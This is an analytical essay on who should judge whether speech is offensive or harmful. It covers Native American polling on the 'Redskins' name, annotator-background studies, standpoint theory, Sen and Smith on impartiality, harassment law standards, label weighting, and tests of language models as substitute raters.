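The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Most Indians Say Name of Washington “Redskins” Is Acceptable* (2004) describes a telephone survey of 65,047 Americans, 768 of whom said they were Native American. Interviewers asked those 768 whether, as Native Americans, they found the name offensive or it didn't bother them. The Washington Post (2016) put the same question by telephone to a random sample of 504 people who identified as Native American. In 2019, the newspaper reported on an online survey of 500 people that also asked respondents to choose the word that best described their feelings about the name. The most common choice was "proud", according to NBC Sports' *Poll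 of Native Americans’ view of Redskins name finds “proud” most common*.

Fryberg, Eason and colleagues then surveyed 1,021 Native Americans from 148 tribes and found that they generally opposed the name (*Unpacking the Mascot Debate*, 2020). Participants rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7, according to ICT, a Native American news outlet. Woodfork (*Study*, 2020) reports that 49% agreed or strongly agreed that the name was offensive, compared with 9% who had called it offensive in each of the telephone surveys.

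| Survey | Respondents | Not offended or not bothered |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2004 | 768 | 90% |
| The Washington Post, 2016 | 504 | 90% |
| Online survey, 2019 | 500 | 68% |
| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | 1,021 | 38% |

Critics argued that the 2016 poll had surveyed the wrong people. The Nation's *On the Shameful and Skewed ‘Redskins’ Poll* objected that the pollsters had not verified anyone's identity and that 56% of respondents were not enrolled in a tribe. Its writer had fifty first cousins enrolled in two Sioux and Navajo nations, none of whom liked the team's name. Suzan Harjo, who had led an earlier legal challenge to the team's trademark, also rejected self-identification as proof of membership, according to The Independent's *Washington Redskins* (2016). The newspaper that ran the poll replied, in an email published by Tiyospaye Now (2016), that self-identification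 is a common and time-tested survey method.

But enrolment can't explain most of the gap between the surveys. In the 2016 poll, 44% of respondents said they were enrolled and 9% of all respondents found the name offensive. Even if every offended person had been enrolled, only about a fifth of the enrolled respondents would have found it offensive. Fryberg and colleagues also relied on self-identification, and people in their sample with tribal affiliations answered much like the whole sample (52% compared with 49%).

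Taking part in tribal or cultural practices mattered more. The University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants* reports that 67% of those who did so frequently found the name offensive. So whether most Native Americans in this survey find the name offensive depends on whom one counts. The claim is false for the whole group who identify as Native American, barely true for those with a tribal affiliation (by a margin that could easily be chance), and clearly true for those active in tribal culture.

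There are at least three explanations for the higher figure. People who take part in tribal life may know more about the word's history and how others use it. They may also feel more loyalty to the group, which could make them quicker to take offence. Or people who already resent such names may be drawn to tribal life. The survey measured everything at once, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. Fryberg and colleagues found that people whose Native American identity was more central to them opposed mascots more, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Politics also mattered, as it had in 2004, when 14% of liberals and 6% of conservatives called the name offensive.

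The wording must account for some of the difference between surveys. The telephone question offered two choices, so someone who disliked the name without being offended by it had to pick whichever seemed closer. In the 2016 poll, 9% found the team's name offensive, but 17% said they would be offended if a non-Native person called them a "redskin", and 21% of those asked thought the word disrespectful. A person could consistently say that the word is disrespectful but that a football team's use of it doesn't bother them.

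How the researchers reached people may also matter. The newspaper drew a random sample, while Fryberg and colleagues used Qualtrics, an online survey platform, according to The Western Journal, a conservative news site. People who answer online surveys may differ from those who answer the telephone, and may find it easier to complain when they aren't speaking to an interviewer.

None of these figures shows whether the name did harm. King (2016), in *On the Washington Post Redskins Poll*, argued that people who took the poll as a vindication of the name had overlooked the harms it excuses and perpetuates. Arianne Eason, one of Fryberg's co-authors, says Native mascots lower Native people's self-esteem and their aspirations to achieve. If so, a mascot might harm someone who honestly says it doesn't bother them. The activist Amanda Blackhorse objected to such polls and told ICT that the people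 who matter are those the mascots have damaged, whether or not other Native Americans agree. For her, group membership isn't what makes a person's answer important.

### Relevant experience

If membership is only a rough sign of experience, researchers could recruit for experience instead. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) did this in *Activating the Annotator*, with 104 raters in the United States and Canada. Each rater scored ten of 30 synthetic posts about immigration, religion, and gender or sexuality, on a scale from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful).

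The researchers chose posts for which experience should have been most likely to matter. Each one could pass as a comment on policy or culture, contained no slurs or threats, and was worded in a way that people in exclusionary communities would recognise. The researchers also included a post only if they thought it plausible that someone with experience of the targeted group would understand it differently from other readers, not just react to it more strongly.

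Half of the raters had passed a screening for relevant experience. They felt that the posts had more to do with their own lives than the other raters did, but the two groups' harm ratings did not differ significantly (p = .61). If experience made no difference to the ratings, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 61% of the time.

Experience may still make a difference. A study with 52 people on each side has only about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of just over half a standard deviation, and will often miss a smaller one. Equal averages can also hide disagreements over individual posts, as they did in the study by Goyal and colleagues.

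The screening also tested for group membership more than for experience. For posts about religion, it selected people from minority religions such as Judaism, Islam and Hinduism. For posts about gender or sexuality, it selected women, non-binary people and people who weren't heterosexual, so a straight woman could count as having relevant experience for a post about gay men. Everyone who passed reported direct personal experience of the topic. But someone can experience religious hostility for years without encountering the phrase in a particular post, and the researchers did not ask whether people had encountered it.

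The result is therefore evidence against using broad categories to find people who will judge harm differently. It is much less relevant to experience with a specific phrase or kind of remark, which helped the raters who recognised a singer's album or a word for cigarettes. In both cases, someone else could look up what the rater knew and see that it changed the meaning of the post. This narrow kind of experience has better support than membership, though mostly from individual examples.

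### Having the experience in mind

Munir and colleagues also tested whether raters use the experience they have. Before labelling posts, 60 of the raters read a short story about a public dispute, such as a town hall meeting over housing for migrants. They then answered up to five questions from a language model about how the subject related to their own lives. The model turned their answers into a first-person account, which they could reread while labelling. The other 44 raters labelled the posts without these steps.

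Raters who had the conversation gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 compared with 2.78) and called more posts clearly harmful (17.3% compared with 9.5%). They also disagreed more with each other. Average entropy was 2.05 bits with the conversation and 1.88 without it, on a scale from 0, when everyone gives a post the same score, to about 2.3, when the answers are spread evenly over all five scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.066 with the conversation and 0.111 without it.

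The conversation also seems to have changed raters' reasons. In a subsample of 24 raters, about half of the explanations given after a conversation drew on personal episodes, group membership or familiar patterns of talk, compared with about a fifth of those from other raters. Appeals to the literal wording alone were much rarer (12.5% compared with 40.8%). The difference in harm ratings was somewhat larger among raters who had not passed the screening for experience. Some of them drew on their social class or where they had grown up to judge posts about gender. Munir and colleagues conclude that a rater's background works more like something a task can activate or leave dormant than like a fixed attribute.

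They acknowledge a less flattering explanation, that raters who had just discussed prejudice with an interviewer may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected. Their main reply is that this would have made the raters agree more with one another, but they agreed less. This reply isn't decisive, because scores will also spread out if some raters take a hint that posts are harmful and others ignore it.

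The reply fits the ratings for some kinds of posts better than others. For posts about religion, average harm ratings were much higher after the conversation (3.33 compared with 2.53) while disagreement was about the same, as one would expect if raters were following a hint. For posts about gender, the average hardly differed but disagreement was much greater, which a simple hint to see more harm can't explain. But there were only six to ten posts of each kind, so neither pattern is firm.

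It is also uncertain whether recalling personal experience caused the change. The raters who had the conversation also read the story about the dispute, while the other raters did neither, so the story alone might have made the first group look harder for hostility. Researchers could test this by giving a third group the same story and a conversation about the dispute that does not involve their own lives.

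Even if the conversation did bring experience to mind, there is no evidence that this made raters more accurate. Some used their own background to justify a lower rating. They reasoned that a post must be harmless because they had never encountered the kind of hostile talk it might belong to, which treats their own ignorance as evidence of harmlessness. Firth was right that a good judge must be able to picture the relevant facts as well as know them, but a rater who vividly pictures the wrong facts may do worse than one who just reads the post.

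Researchers can also ask raters to write down what they have in mind. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a job and one for a beauty product. The workers then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, marked which parts of their identity seemed relevant and explained why.

Some of the workers became more aware of what they didn't know. One white man admitted that he sometimes found it difficult to relate to what ethnic minorities go through. Another worker called the job advertisement very fair, then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who spoke the language perfectly. This looks like a real improvement, because anyone can check that the requirement has this effect. But the study had no comparison group, and the worker might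 have noticed the problem on a second reading without any questions about identity.

The records of identity were not always accurate either. One Black woman objected that the beauty advertisement would make people on low incomes feel excluded, but marked gender as the relevant part of her identity. Other workers wrote almost nothing, perhaps because the questions were too personal or took too long. In follow-up interviews, some workers described painful memories or guilt about their advantages. A company that wanted such records for every label would demand a lot from workers it pays to work quickly.

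Still, workers who belonged to the same group gave different explanations. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One Black woman wrote that this made her feel good, because she was unhappy with the way her skin looked and felt. Another objected that it treated skin that wasn't white as inferior. Both may have drawn on experience of how people treat dark skin, but the second woman also identified the assumption behind the promise.

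### Critical understanding or shared politics

Most standpoint theorists would expect this difference, since they think a standpoint has to be achieved and doesn't come with membership. *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), an early study of hate speech labels, offers some evidence about people who had made a deliberate effort to understand prejudice. It compared the labels of feminist and antiracist activists, whom Zeerak Waseem treated as experts, with those of crowd workers. The crowd workers flagged more posts as hate speech, even though, as Chance and colleagues note, both groups had received training.

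The activists flagged fewer posts as hateful than the crowd workers did, which is the opposite of what you would expect if activists saw hatred everywhere. The activists may have recognised more of the harmless posts, while crowd workers flagged ugly words they weren't sure about. But the activists may also have missed more of the hateful posts, and the totals don't show which happened.

The activists' politics could also have made them flag fewer posts. They used criteria from *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (Waseem and Hovy, 2016), which are based on critical race theory, the study of how law and social institutions maintain racial inequality. Dorn and colleagues later used a list with the same basis, which counts a post as harmful if, for example, an outsider attacks a minority, negatively stereotypes one, or criticises one without a well-founded argument. A rater who accepts the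 theory behind such a list may not flag abuse of white people or men, while a crowd worker flags it as ordinary hatred. The two raters could understand the post equally well but disagree about what hate speech is.

A shared theory may help people notice what others miss, so it isn't in itself a sign of bias. But activists who agree that an argument about immigration is unfounded may agree only because they share a view about immigration.

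Researchers therefore need to split critical understanding into knowledge of how prejudiced language works and acceptance of a view about which criticisms of a group are fair. They could do this by recruiting people who have similar knowledge but different politics. A former white nationalist, for instance, knows the movement's codes well and may still reject critical race theory. If former white nationalists and antiracist activists recognised the same phrases as coded contempt when most crowd workers did not, shared politics would be a poor explanation for their agreement. If the two groups agreed about the codes but disagreed about whether a post's criticism of a minority was well founded, researchers would have reason to treat both as experts on what the phrases mean and to get a standard of fair criticism from somewhere else.

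## Combining the testimony of those affected with an impartial verdict

People who know exactly what "globalists" conveys may be partial about which uses of it are wrong, while people with no stake may not know what it conveys. The obvious response is to combine the knowledge of the first group with the impartiality of the second. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, and American courts have used one for decades in workplace harassment cases.

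### Where an inquiry begins

Suppose a platform keeps removing posts in which gay men greet each other with a reclaimed slur. To check its decisions, it asks three more employees to label the posts, and all three call them hateful. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains that when different observers repeat an observation, the values on which they differ will show up in their results, but a belief they all share will not. If everyone at the company thinks a slur is always an insult, asking more employees will only produce more agreement, so the check is weaker than it looks.

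Harding's remedy, strong objectivity, is to begin research from the lives of marginalised people and to examine the researchers as critically as what they study. The platform would start by asking its users' question: why do their greetings keep disappearing? Harding says that marginalised lives provide the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions", and the answer here may well lie elsewhere, such as in a list of banned words that nobody at the company has questioned.

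This version of standpoint theory gives outsiders a substantial role. Harding points out that Hegel wasn't a slave and that Marx and Engels weren't factory workers, and she credits John Stuart Mill and Frederick Douglass with original feminist knowledge. But outsiders have to listen to marginalised people, learn their history and look for their own part in keeping them at a disadvantage. Harding also wants to keep the notion of objectivity, because she thinks people need it to mark the gap between how a group wants the world to be and how it is. She rejects the idea that objective research must be free of all values, though Arzberger and colleagues describe her as treating objectivity itself as an obstruction.

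The best-known objection is the bias paradox, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Helen Longino and Susan Hekman. If nobody can judge from a neutral position, nobody can say that marginalised lives are a better place to start. Kristina Rolin replies that this assumes a standard of impartiality must rest on beliefs that don't depend on anyone's social position. People can instead use standards that everyone involved accepts for now and that anyone may challenge with a reason. That seems right about the greetings, since the employees and the users could both accept that a warm reply from the recipient is evidence of friendliness, whatever else they disagree about. Rolin's reply helps less when the two sides don't accept any common test.

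A more practical limitation for a moderator is that strong objectivity provides no test for when an inquiry is finished. Two teams could start from the users' complaints, examine their own assumptions honestly and still disagree about a post.

### Judges from far away

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen also worries about beliefs that everyone in a group shares, and wants to hear from people outside the group. As Bréban and Gilardone (2020) describe, Sen has claimed since a 2002 article that his theory of justice derives from Adam Smith's impartial spectator. Sen calls impartiality closed when only members of a fixed group may judge, and open when judges can come from anywhere. His main example of closed impartiality is John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their own society without knowing what place they will have in it. Not knowing their place prevents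 people from favouring themselves, but it does nothing about prejudices they all share. Sen illustrates such prejudices with Smith's observation that the ancient Greeks were so used to infanticide that even their philosophers defended it.

Sen gives two reasons for listening to other people. They may be entitled to a say because the decision affects them, or they may notice something that others have missed. Only the second reason concerns accuracy, and it can apply to people with no connection to the case.

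However, distant judges lack local knowledge as well as local prejudice. In Britain "Asian" usually refers to people whose families came from countries such as India and Pakistan, so a British rater may find "All asians love kung fu movies" more baffling than offensive. Distant judges are therefore more useful for the moral verdict than for working out what a remark conveys. Once someone has explained the remark, they may be surprised that Americans tolerate it, or that Americans object to it so strongly.

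*The impartiality of Smith's spectator* (2018) objects that Smith can't give Sen what he needs, because the spectator is a product of socialisation and passes on conventional moral norms. When we imagine how a stranger from far away would judge us, we are likely to give the stranger our own society's opinions. Fraser (2014), in *Distant voices*, accepts that Sen's device is important but doubts that people can do what it demands. Psychological research reported in *The Partially Impartial Spectator* (2023) gives some support to this doubt, finding that trying to be impartial often strengthens people's prejudice against others and their bias in their own favour. If so, telling raters to "be impartial" could make their judgments worse.

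These are good objections to imagining distant judges but weaker objections to asking real ones, who can give answers that nobody at home would have thought of. Still, people everywhere are socialised, and some prejudices, such as contempt for disabled people, are common in many societies. Sen also accepts that people who reason impartially may agree about only some comparisons. A theory of justice can reasonably leave the rest unresolved, but a moderator has to keep the post or remove it.

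### Witnesses and a judge

In a third approach, the people a remark is about testify to what it conveys, how often they hear it and what tends to follow. A well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter then decides whether the remark wrongs them. Similarly, a handwriting expert tells a court who wrote a letter, and the jury decides whether the writer is guilty.

The main worry is that a spectator who hasn't had the experience won't understand the testimony. The woman whose colleague praised her English can easily explain how often she hears this, and that the next question is often where she is really from. It is harder to convey how bad it feels. She might compare it to being the only passenger whose ticket the inspector checks, every day, rather than to being insulted. A spectator who has been singled out in some other way can use this comparison to judge roughly how much the remark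 bothers her, but one who has never experienced anything similar will probably underestimate it and has no way of noticing the mistake.

Still, people can sometimes understand how bad something is without having felt it. Doctors who have never had a kidney stone know that it is among the worst pains because many patients have told them so and compared it with other pains. A spectator could learn how bad certain remarks are in the same way, from many witnesses with different experiences. But whoever gives the final verdict also decides which witnesses are credible, and a spectator who thinks the witnesses are exaggerating will learn little from them.

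The facts are also hard to separate from the verdict. A witness who calls a remark "demeaning" uses one word both to describe what it conveyed and to condemn it. A spectator who ignores all such words loses much of the testimony, but one who accepts them lets the witness decide part of the case. The spectator can do better by asking what made the remark demeaning.

### The reasonable woman

American law forbids employers to discriminate by sex, which includes letting harassment make a workplace hostile or abusive. Judges deciding whether this has happened can't rely only on the complainant's view, because an employer would then be liable whenever an unusually sensitive employee took offence.

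In *Ellison v. Brady* (1991), a federal appeals court asked how a reasonable woman would see the conduct in a sexual harassment case. Kerry Ellison, an Internal Revenue Service agent in San Mateo, California, said that a co-worker, Sterling Gray, had written her love letters and talked about sex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Who’s Reasonable When Sexual Harassment Charges Fly?* A lower court had rejected her case, but the appeals court reversed that decision and said that a standard that ignores sex "tends to be male-biased". Courts had for years referred to a "reasonable man", and a report in the Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that judges had more recently just replaced "man" with "person".

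The appeals court reasoned that because women are sexually assaulted much more often than men, a woman may sensibly worry that mild harassment will lead to violence. A man who rarely has to think about this danger may see the letters as merely awkward.

Critics complained that the standard stereotypes women. It can suggest that women are more delicate than men and that they all see things the same way. Haag (1993), in *The Reasonable Woman Standard*, argued that it perpetuates sex discrimination at work. The dissenting judge in *Ellison* objected that the majority had produced no evidence that men can't see what women see. Courts could reduce the stereotyping by being more specific, and a few years later the same appeals court suggested that a complainant's race, age, disability or sexual orientation might matter too. But every characteristic they add makes the reasonable woman more like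 the complainant, and if they add enough, the standard is no longer independent of the complainant's own judgment.

The charge is a fairer criticism of the standard's name than of the court's reason for adopting it. The risk of assault is a fact that men can learn. The court could have asked what a reasonable person who knew that fact would think, without implying that women are more sensitive by nature.

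### The two-part test

The conduct in *Teresa Harris, Petitioner v. Forklift Systems, Inc* (1993), a US Supreme Court case, was cruder. Harris was a manager at an equipment rental company whose president, Charles Hardy, told her in front of other employees, "You're a woman, what do you know". He suggested that they go to a Holiday Inn to negotiate her raise, and he asked her and other women to take coins out of his front trouser pocket. When she complained, Hardy said he had only been joking, apologised and promised to stop. A few weeks later he asked whether she had promised a customer sex to win his business, and she then collected her pay cheque and quit.

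The lower court called it a close case and ruled against her. It asked how "a reasonable woman manager" would have reacted, and decided that such a woman would have been offended but still able to do her job. So a judge can name the insider's point of view as the standard and still reject the insider's claim. Whether the judge understood what it was like to work for Hardy is a separate question.

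The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision and set out a test with a subjective and an objective part. The victim must have found the workplace abusive, and a reasonable person must be likely to find it abusive too. She doesn't have to show psychological damage. To apply the objective part, a court considers all the circumstances, including how frequent and severe the conduct was, whether it was threatening or humiliating, and whether it interfered with work. In a 1998 case, the Court specified that the reasonable person should judge from the victim's position, which is close to how Smith's spectator judges an injury.

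Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but complained that words like "abusive" leave juries "virtually unguided", and that adding "objectively" doesn't help. He admitted he couldn't think of a better test. His complaint also applies to labelling, because a rater who is told to be reasonable still doesn't know how much harm is enough.

Under the two-part test, the victim's testimony can establish that she found the workplace abusive, and it is evidence about the circumstances, but it can't settle the objective part. This makes sense when the question is whether someone's working life got worse. The test is the wrong way to decide what a remark conveys, because a slur that no target hears would fail the subjective part and still express contempt.

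Requiring two people to agree also has a drawback. Suppose a platform removes a comment only if one in-group rater and one out-group rater both flag it. In case A of the invented example, where in-group raters are better at telling harmful comments from harmless ones, the platform would miss about 100 of 300 harmful comments and wrongly remove about 74 of 700 harmless ones. A single in-group rater would miss 15 and wrongly flag 245. The joint rule makes fewer mistakes in total but leaves up more than six times as many harmful comments.

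### How much a label should count

Rather than give either side a veto, a researcher can weigh each label by how much evidence it provides. This depends on how much more often a rater gives that label to harmful comments than to harmless ones:

weight of a label = share of harmful comments given it ÷ share of harmless comments given it

To combine several labels, the researcher starts with the odds that a comment is harmful and multiplies them by the weight of each label. In case A, in-group raters flag 95% of harmful comments and 35% of harmless ones, so a "harmful" label from one of them multiplies the odds by 95 ÷ 35, or about 2.7. A "not harmful" label multiplies them by 5 ÷ 65, or 1/13. In case B, in-group raters differ from outsiders mainly in flagging more readily.

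| | "Harmful" multiplies the odds by | "Not harmful" divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Out-group rater | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| In-group rater, case A | 2.7 | 13 |
| In-group rater, case B | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Suppose two outsiders call a comment harmful and one insider calls it harmless. A majority vote would label it harmful. If 30% of comments are harmful, the odds of harm start at 0.43, and the two outsiders' labels raise them to 2.3, a 70% chance. The insider's label then lowers the odds to 0.18 (a 15% chance) in case A and to 0.79 (a 44% chance) in case B.

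The majority is therefore probably wrong in both cases, even though the insider in case B is hardly better than the outsiders at telling harmful comments from harmless ones. This is because someone who flags comments readily gives stronger evidence when they don't flag one. For the same reason, their "harmful" labels are less informative. If the insider calls a comment harmful and both outsiders call it harmless, the chance of harm is only about 18% in case A and 13% in case B.

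That result may not hold for coded remarks, because the weights in the table are averages over every kind of comment. In the remark about keeping "them" from coming here, for example, the insiders may have recognised a code that the outsiders missed. Suppose that, among possible dogwhistles, insiders flag 90% of the harmful ones and outsiders flag only 25%, while both flag 20% of the harmless ones. If one insider flagged a comment and two outsiders did not, there would then be a 63% chance that it was harmful. So a researcher should work out separate weights for coded remarks, reclaimed slurs and plain insults if there are enough test comments of each kind.

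The calculation also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether a comment is harmful, knowing one rater's label doesn't help us predict another's. This assumption fails when outsiders have all misunderstood the same greeting. If the two outsiders always give the same label, the second adds no evidence, and the chance of harm in the original example falls to 7% in case A and 25% in case B. In-group raters can share errors too, so three of them shouldn't automatically count three times as much as one.

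Researchers can measure the weights by testing raters on comments whose status they know independently. Otherwise, they can try a method that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for doctors' records. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each rater errs, uses these estimates to improve the guess, and repeats until the answers stop changing. But, as with a Rasch model, an insider who notices a code that most raters miss will look unreliable.

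### Predicting what the group would say

Many comments will never be rated by anyone from the group they are about. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to predict how members of that group would rate them by combining two programs. One identifies the group a comment likely targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular person would find the comment, on a scale from 0 to 4, based on its text, the person's demographic details and their answers to a survey about life online.

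The program's predictions of a group's average rating were off by 0.59 points on average. This improved on the 0.76 for a program given no information about the raters, but it is still more than half a point. In a check of 100 comments, the program identified exactly the right set of groups 58% of the time and at least part of the set 81% of the time, so it would have consulted the wrong people for roughly one comment in five.

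Giving a program a rater's opinion on whether toxic posts were a problem helped about as little as giving it the rater's race. The errors were 0.87 and 0.88, compared with 0.88 for a program that had only the text. Combining opinion and race with the types of social media the rater used reduced the error to 0.79, as good as the full set of demographic details.

Fleisig and colleagues think members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms it, but they tested only whether a program can predict members' ratings. Even if the members are right, a predicted label is weaker evidence than a real one. Suppose a program guesses the insider's label correctly 80% of the time. In case A, a real "not harmful" label divides the odds of harm by 13, but a predicted one divides them by only about 2.6, little more than an outsider's label does. The comment that two outsiders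 called harmful would then have a 48% chance of being harmful, compared with 15% given the insider's real label.

Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend their method as "an aid rather than a replacement" for recruiting more diverse raters. It can flag comments on which the group probably disagrees with the majority, so that a company knows when to pay for labels from members of the group or send a post to a human moderator. They also predict how much members will disagree with one another, which helps avoid treating a group as if it had one opinion.

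An earlier system by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues (2022) let its user choose the characteristics of a "jury" of simulated raters. Fleisig and colleagues automated this choice because the user may not recognise whom a comment targets. Since then, projects such as PRISM and Community Alignment have published people's judgements along with details such as age and nationality, while *ModelCitizens* collected in-group labels directly. Other researchers try to infer a rater's outlook from the pattern of their labels. Arzberger and colleagues object that these approaches leave researchers to guess which parts of a person's background mattered to a judgement, when they could ask the person.

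### Language models as substitute judges

An even cheaper option is to ask a language model to play the insider. Giorgi and colleagues tried this with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each of about 136,000 labels, they gave a model the rater's demographic profile and asked it to label the same post in that role. They then examined 1,950 pairings of a rater characteristic with a target characteristic, such as Christian raters and bisexual targets. Human raters with the characteristic differed significantly from other raters in 900 of these pairings, while the model's imitations did so in only 65.

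Even when the profile changed the imitations' ratings, the change rarely matched the difference among humans. In the 36 pairings where both humans and imitations showed a significant difference, the imitations' lean towards seeing more or less hate was uncorrelated with the humans' (−0.105). This rules out a strong positive relationship, but 36 pairings are too few to rule out a weak one. Three other models gave similar results. All four were small, with at most about 11 billion parameters, and far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at such imitation.

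A better imitation might still lack the insider's knowledge. A model that plays a Black woman has learned from text both by and about Black women, so it could reproduce outsiders' stereotypes as easily as insiders' experience.

Models may be poor impartial spectators, even though they gain nothing from the verdict and have read more than any person could. Platforms are already beginning to use them this way, by giving them a written policy to apply. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models and four moderation systems could tell reclaimed from derogatory uses of slurs in the 300 posts that Chance and colleagues had asked group members to label. Agreement with the members' majority label ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. For the n-word, nearly every system scored below zero, which is worse than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed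 uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than all but two of the systems.

A human member wouldn't match the majority perfectly either. If members agree about reclamation as much as they did about whether the posts were derogatory and make independent errors, and if half of the posts are reclaimed uses, one more member would have a kappa of roughly 0.35 to 0.53 with the majority. The best systems came close to 0.35, and most fell well short of it.

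Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the human raters and the models had different instructions. The raters had to suppose that the author belonged to the group. The models' basic instructions did not mention the author, so a model could reasonably have treated the author as a hostile outsider and labelled the same post derogatory. A second set of instructions defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the models to assume that the author was a member. With these, GPT-4o and two other systems built or run in the same way identified reclaimed uses better, but two models got worse. Chance and Chang attribute the changes to the definitions, but the information about the author could explain some of them just as well. An experiment that supplied only the definitions or only that information would show how much each contributed.

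The moderation systems also differed in which questions they could be used to answer. WildGuard, built to detect harmful requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed post. Chance and Chang counted each flag as a "derogatory" answer, although they had never put that question to WildGuard. Another system, ShieldGemma, scores how likely a post is to break a written policy. When Chance and Chang added to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, ShieldGemma's scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They describe this as a general shift that didn't help the system tell the two apart. That is partly right, since the system became more lenient towards real abuse, but the larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests it may also have become slightly better at distinguishing them.

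The models' explanations were not a reliable sign of understanding. After receiving the definitions, the models repeated the wording of the definitions whichever answer they gave, which gave other people nothing to check. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, became one of the most distinctive words even in their explanations of why a slur was derogatory.

These were again older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do. They also can't show whether any model would make a good spectator, because the test measured only agreement with insiders. To test that, researchers would have to give a model the members' testimony about a remark and compare its verdict with an independent finding.

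Chance and Chang recommend that platforms have human reviewers check posts whose meaning depends on the speaker. For the gay men whose greetings keep disappearing, this will help only if the reviewer knows the greeting or asks someone who does.
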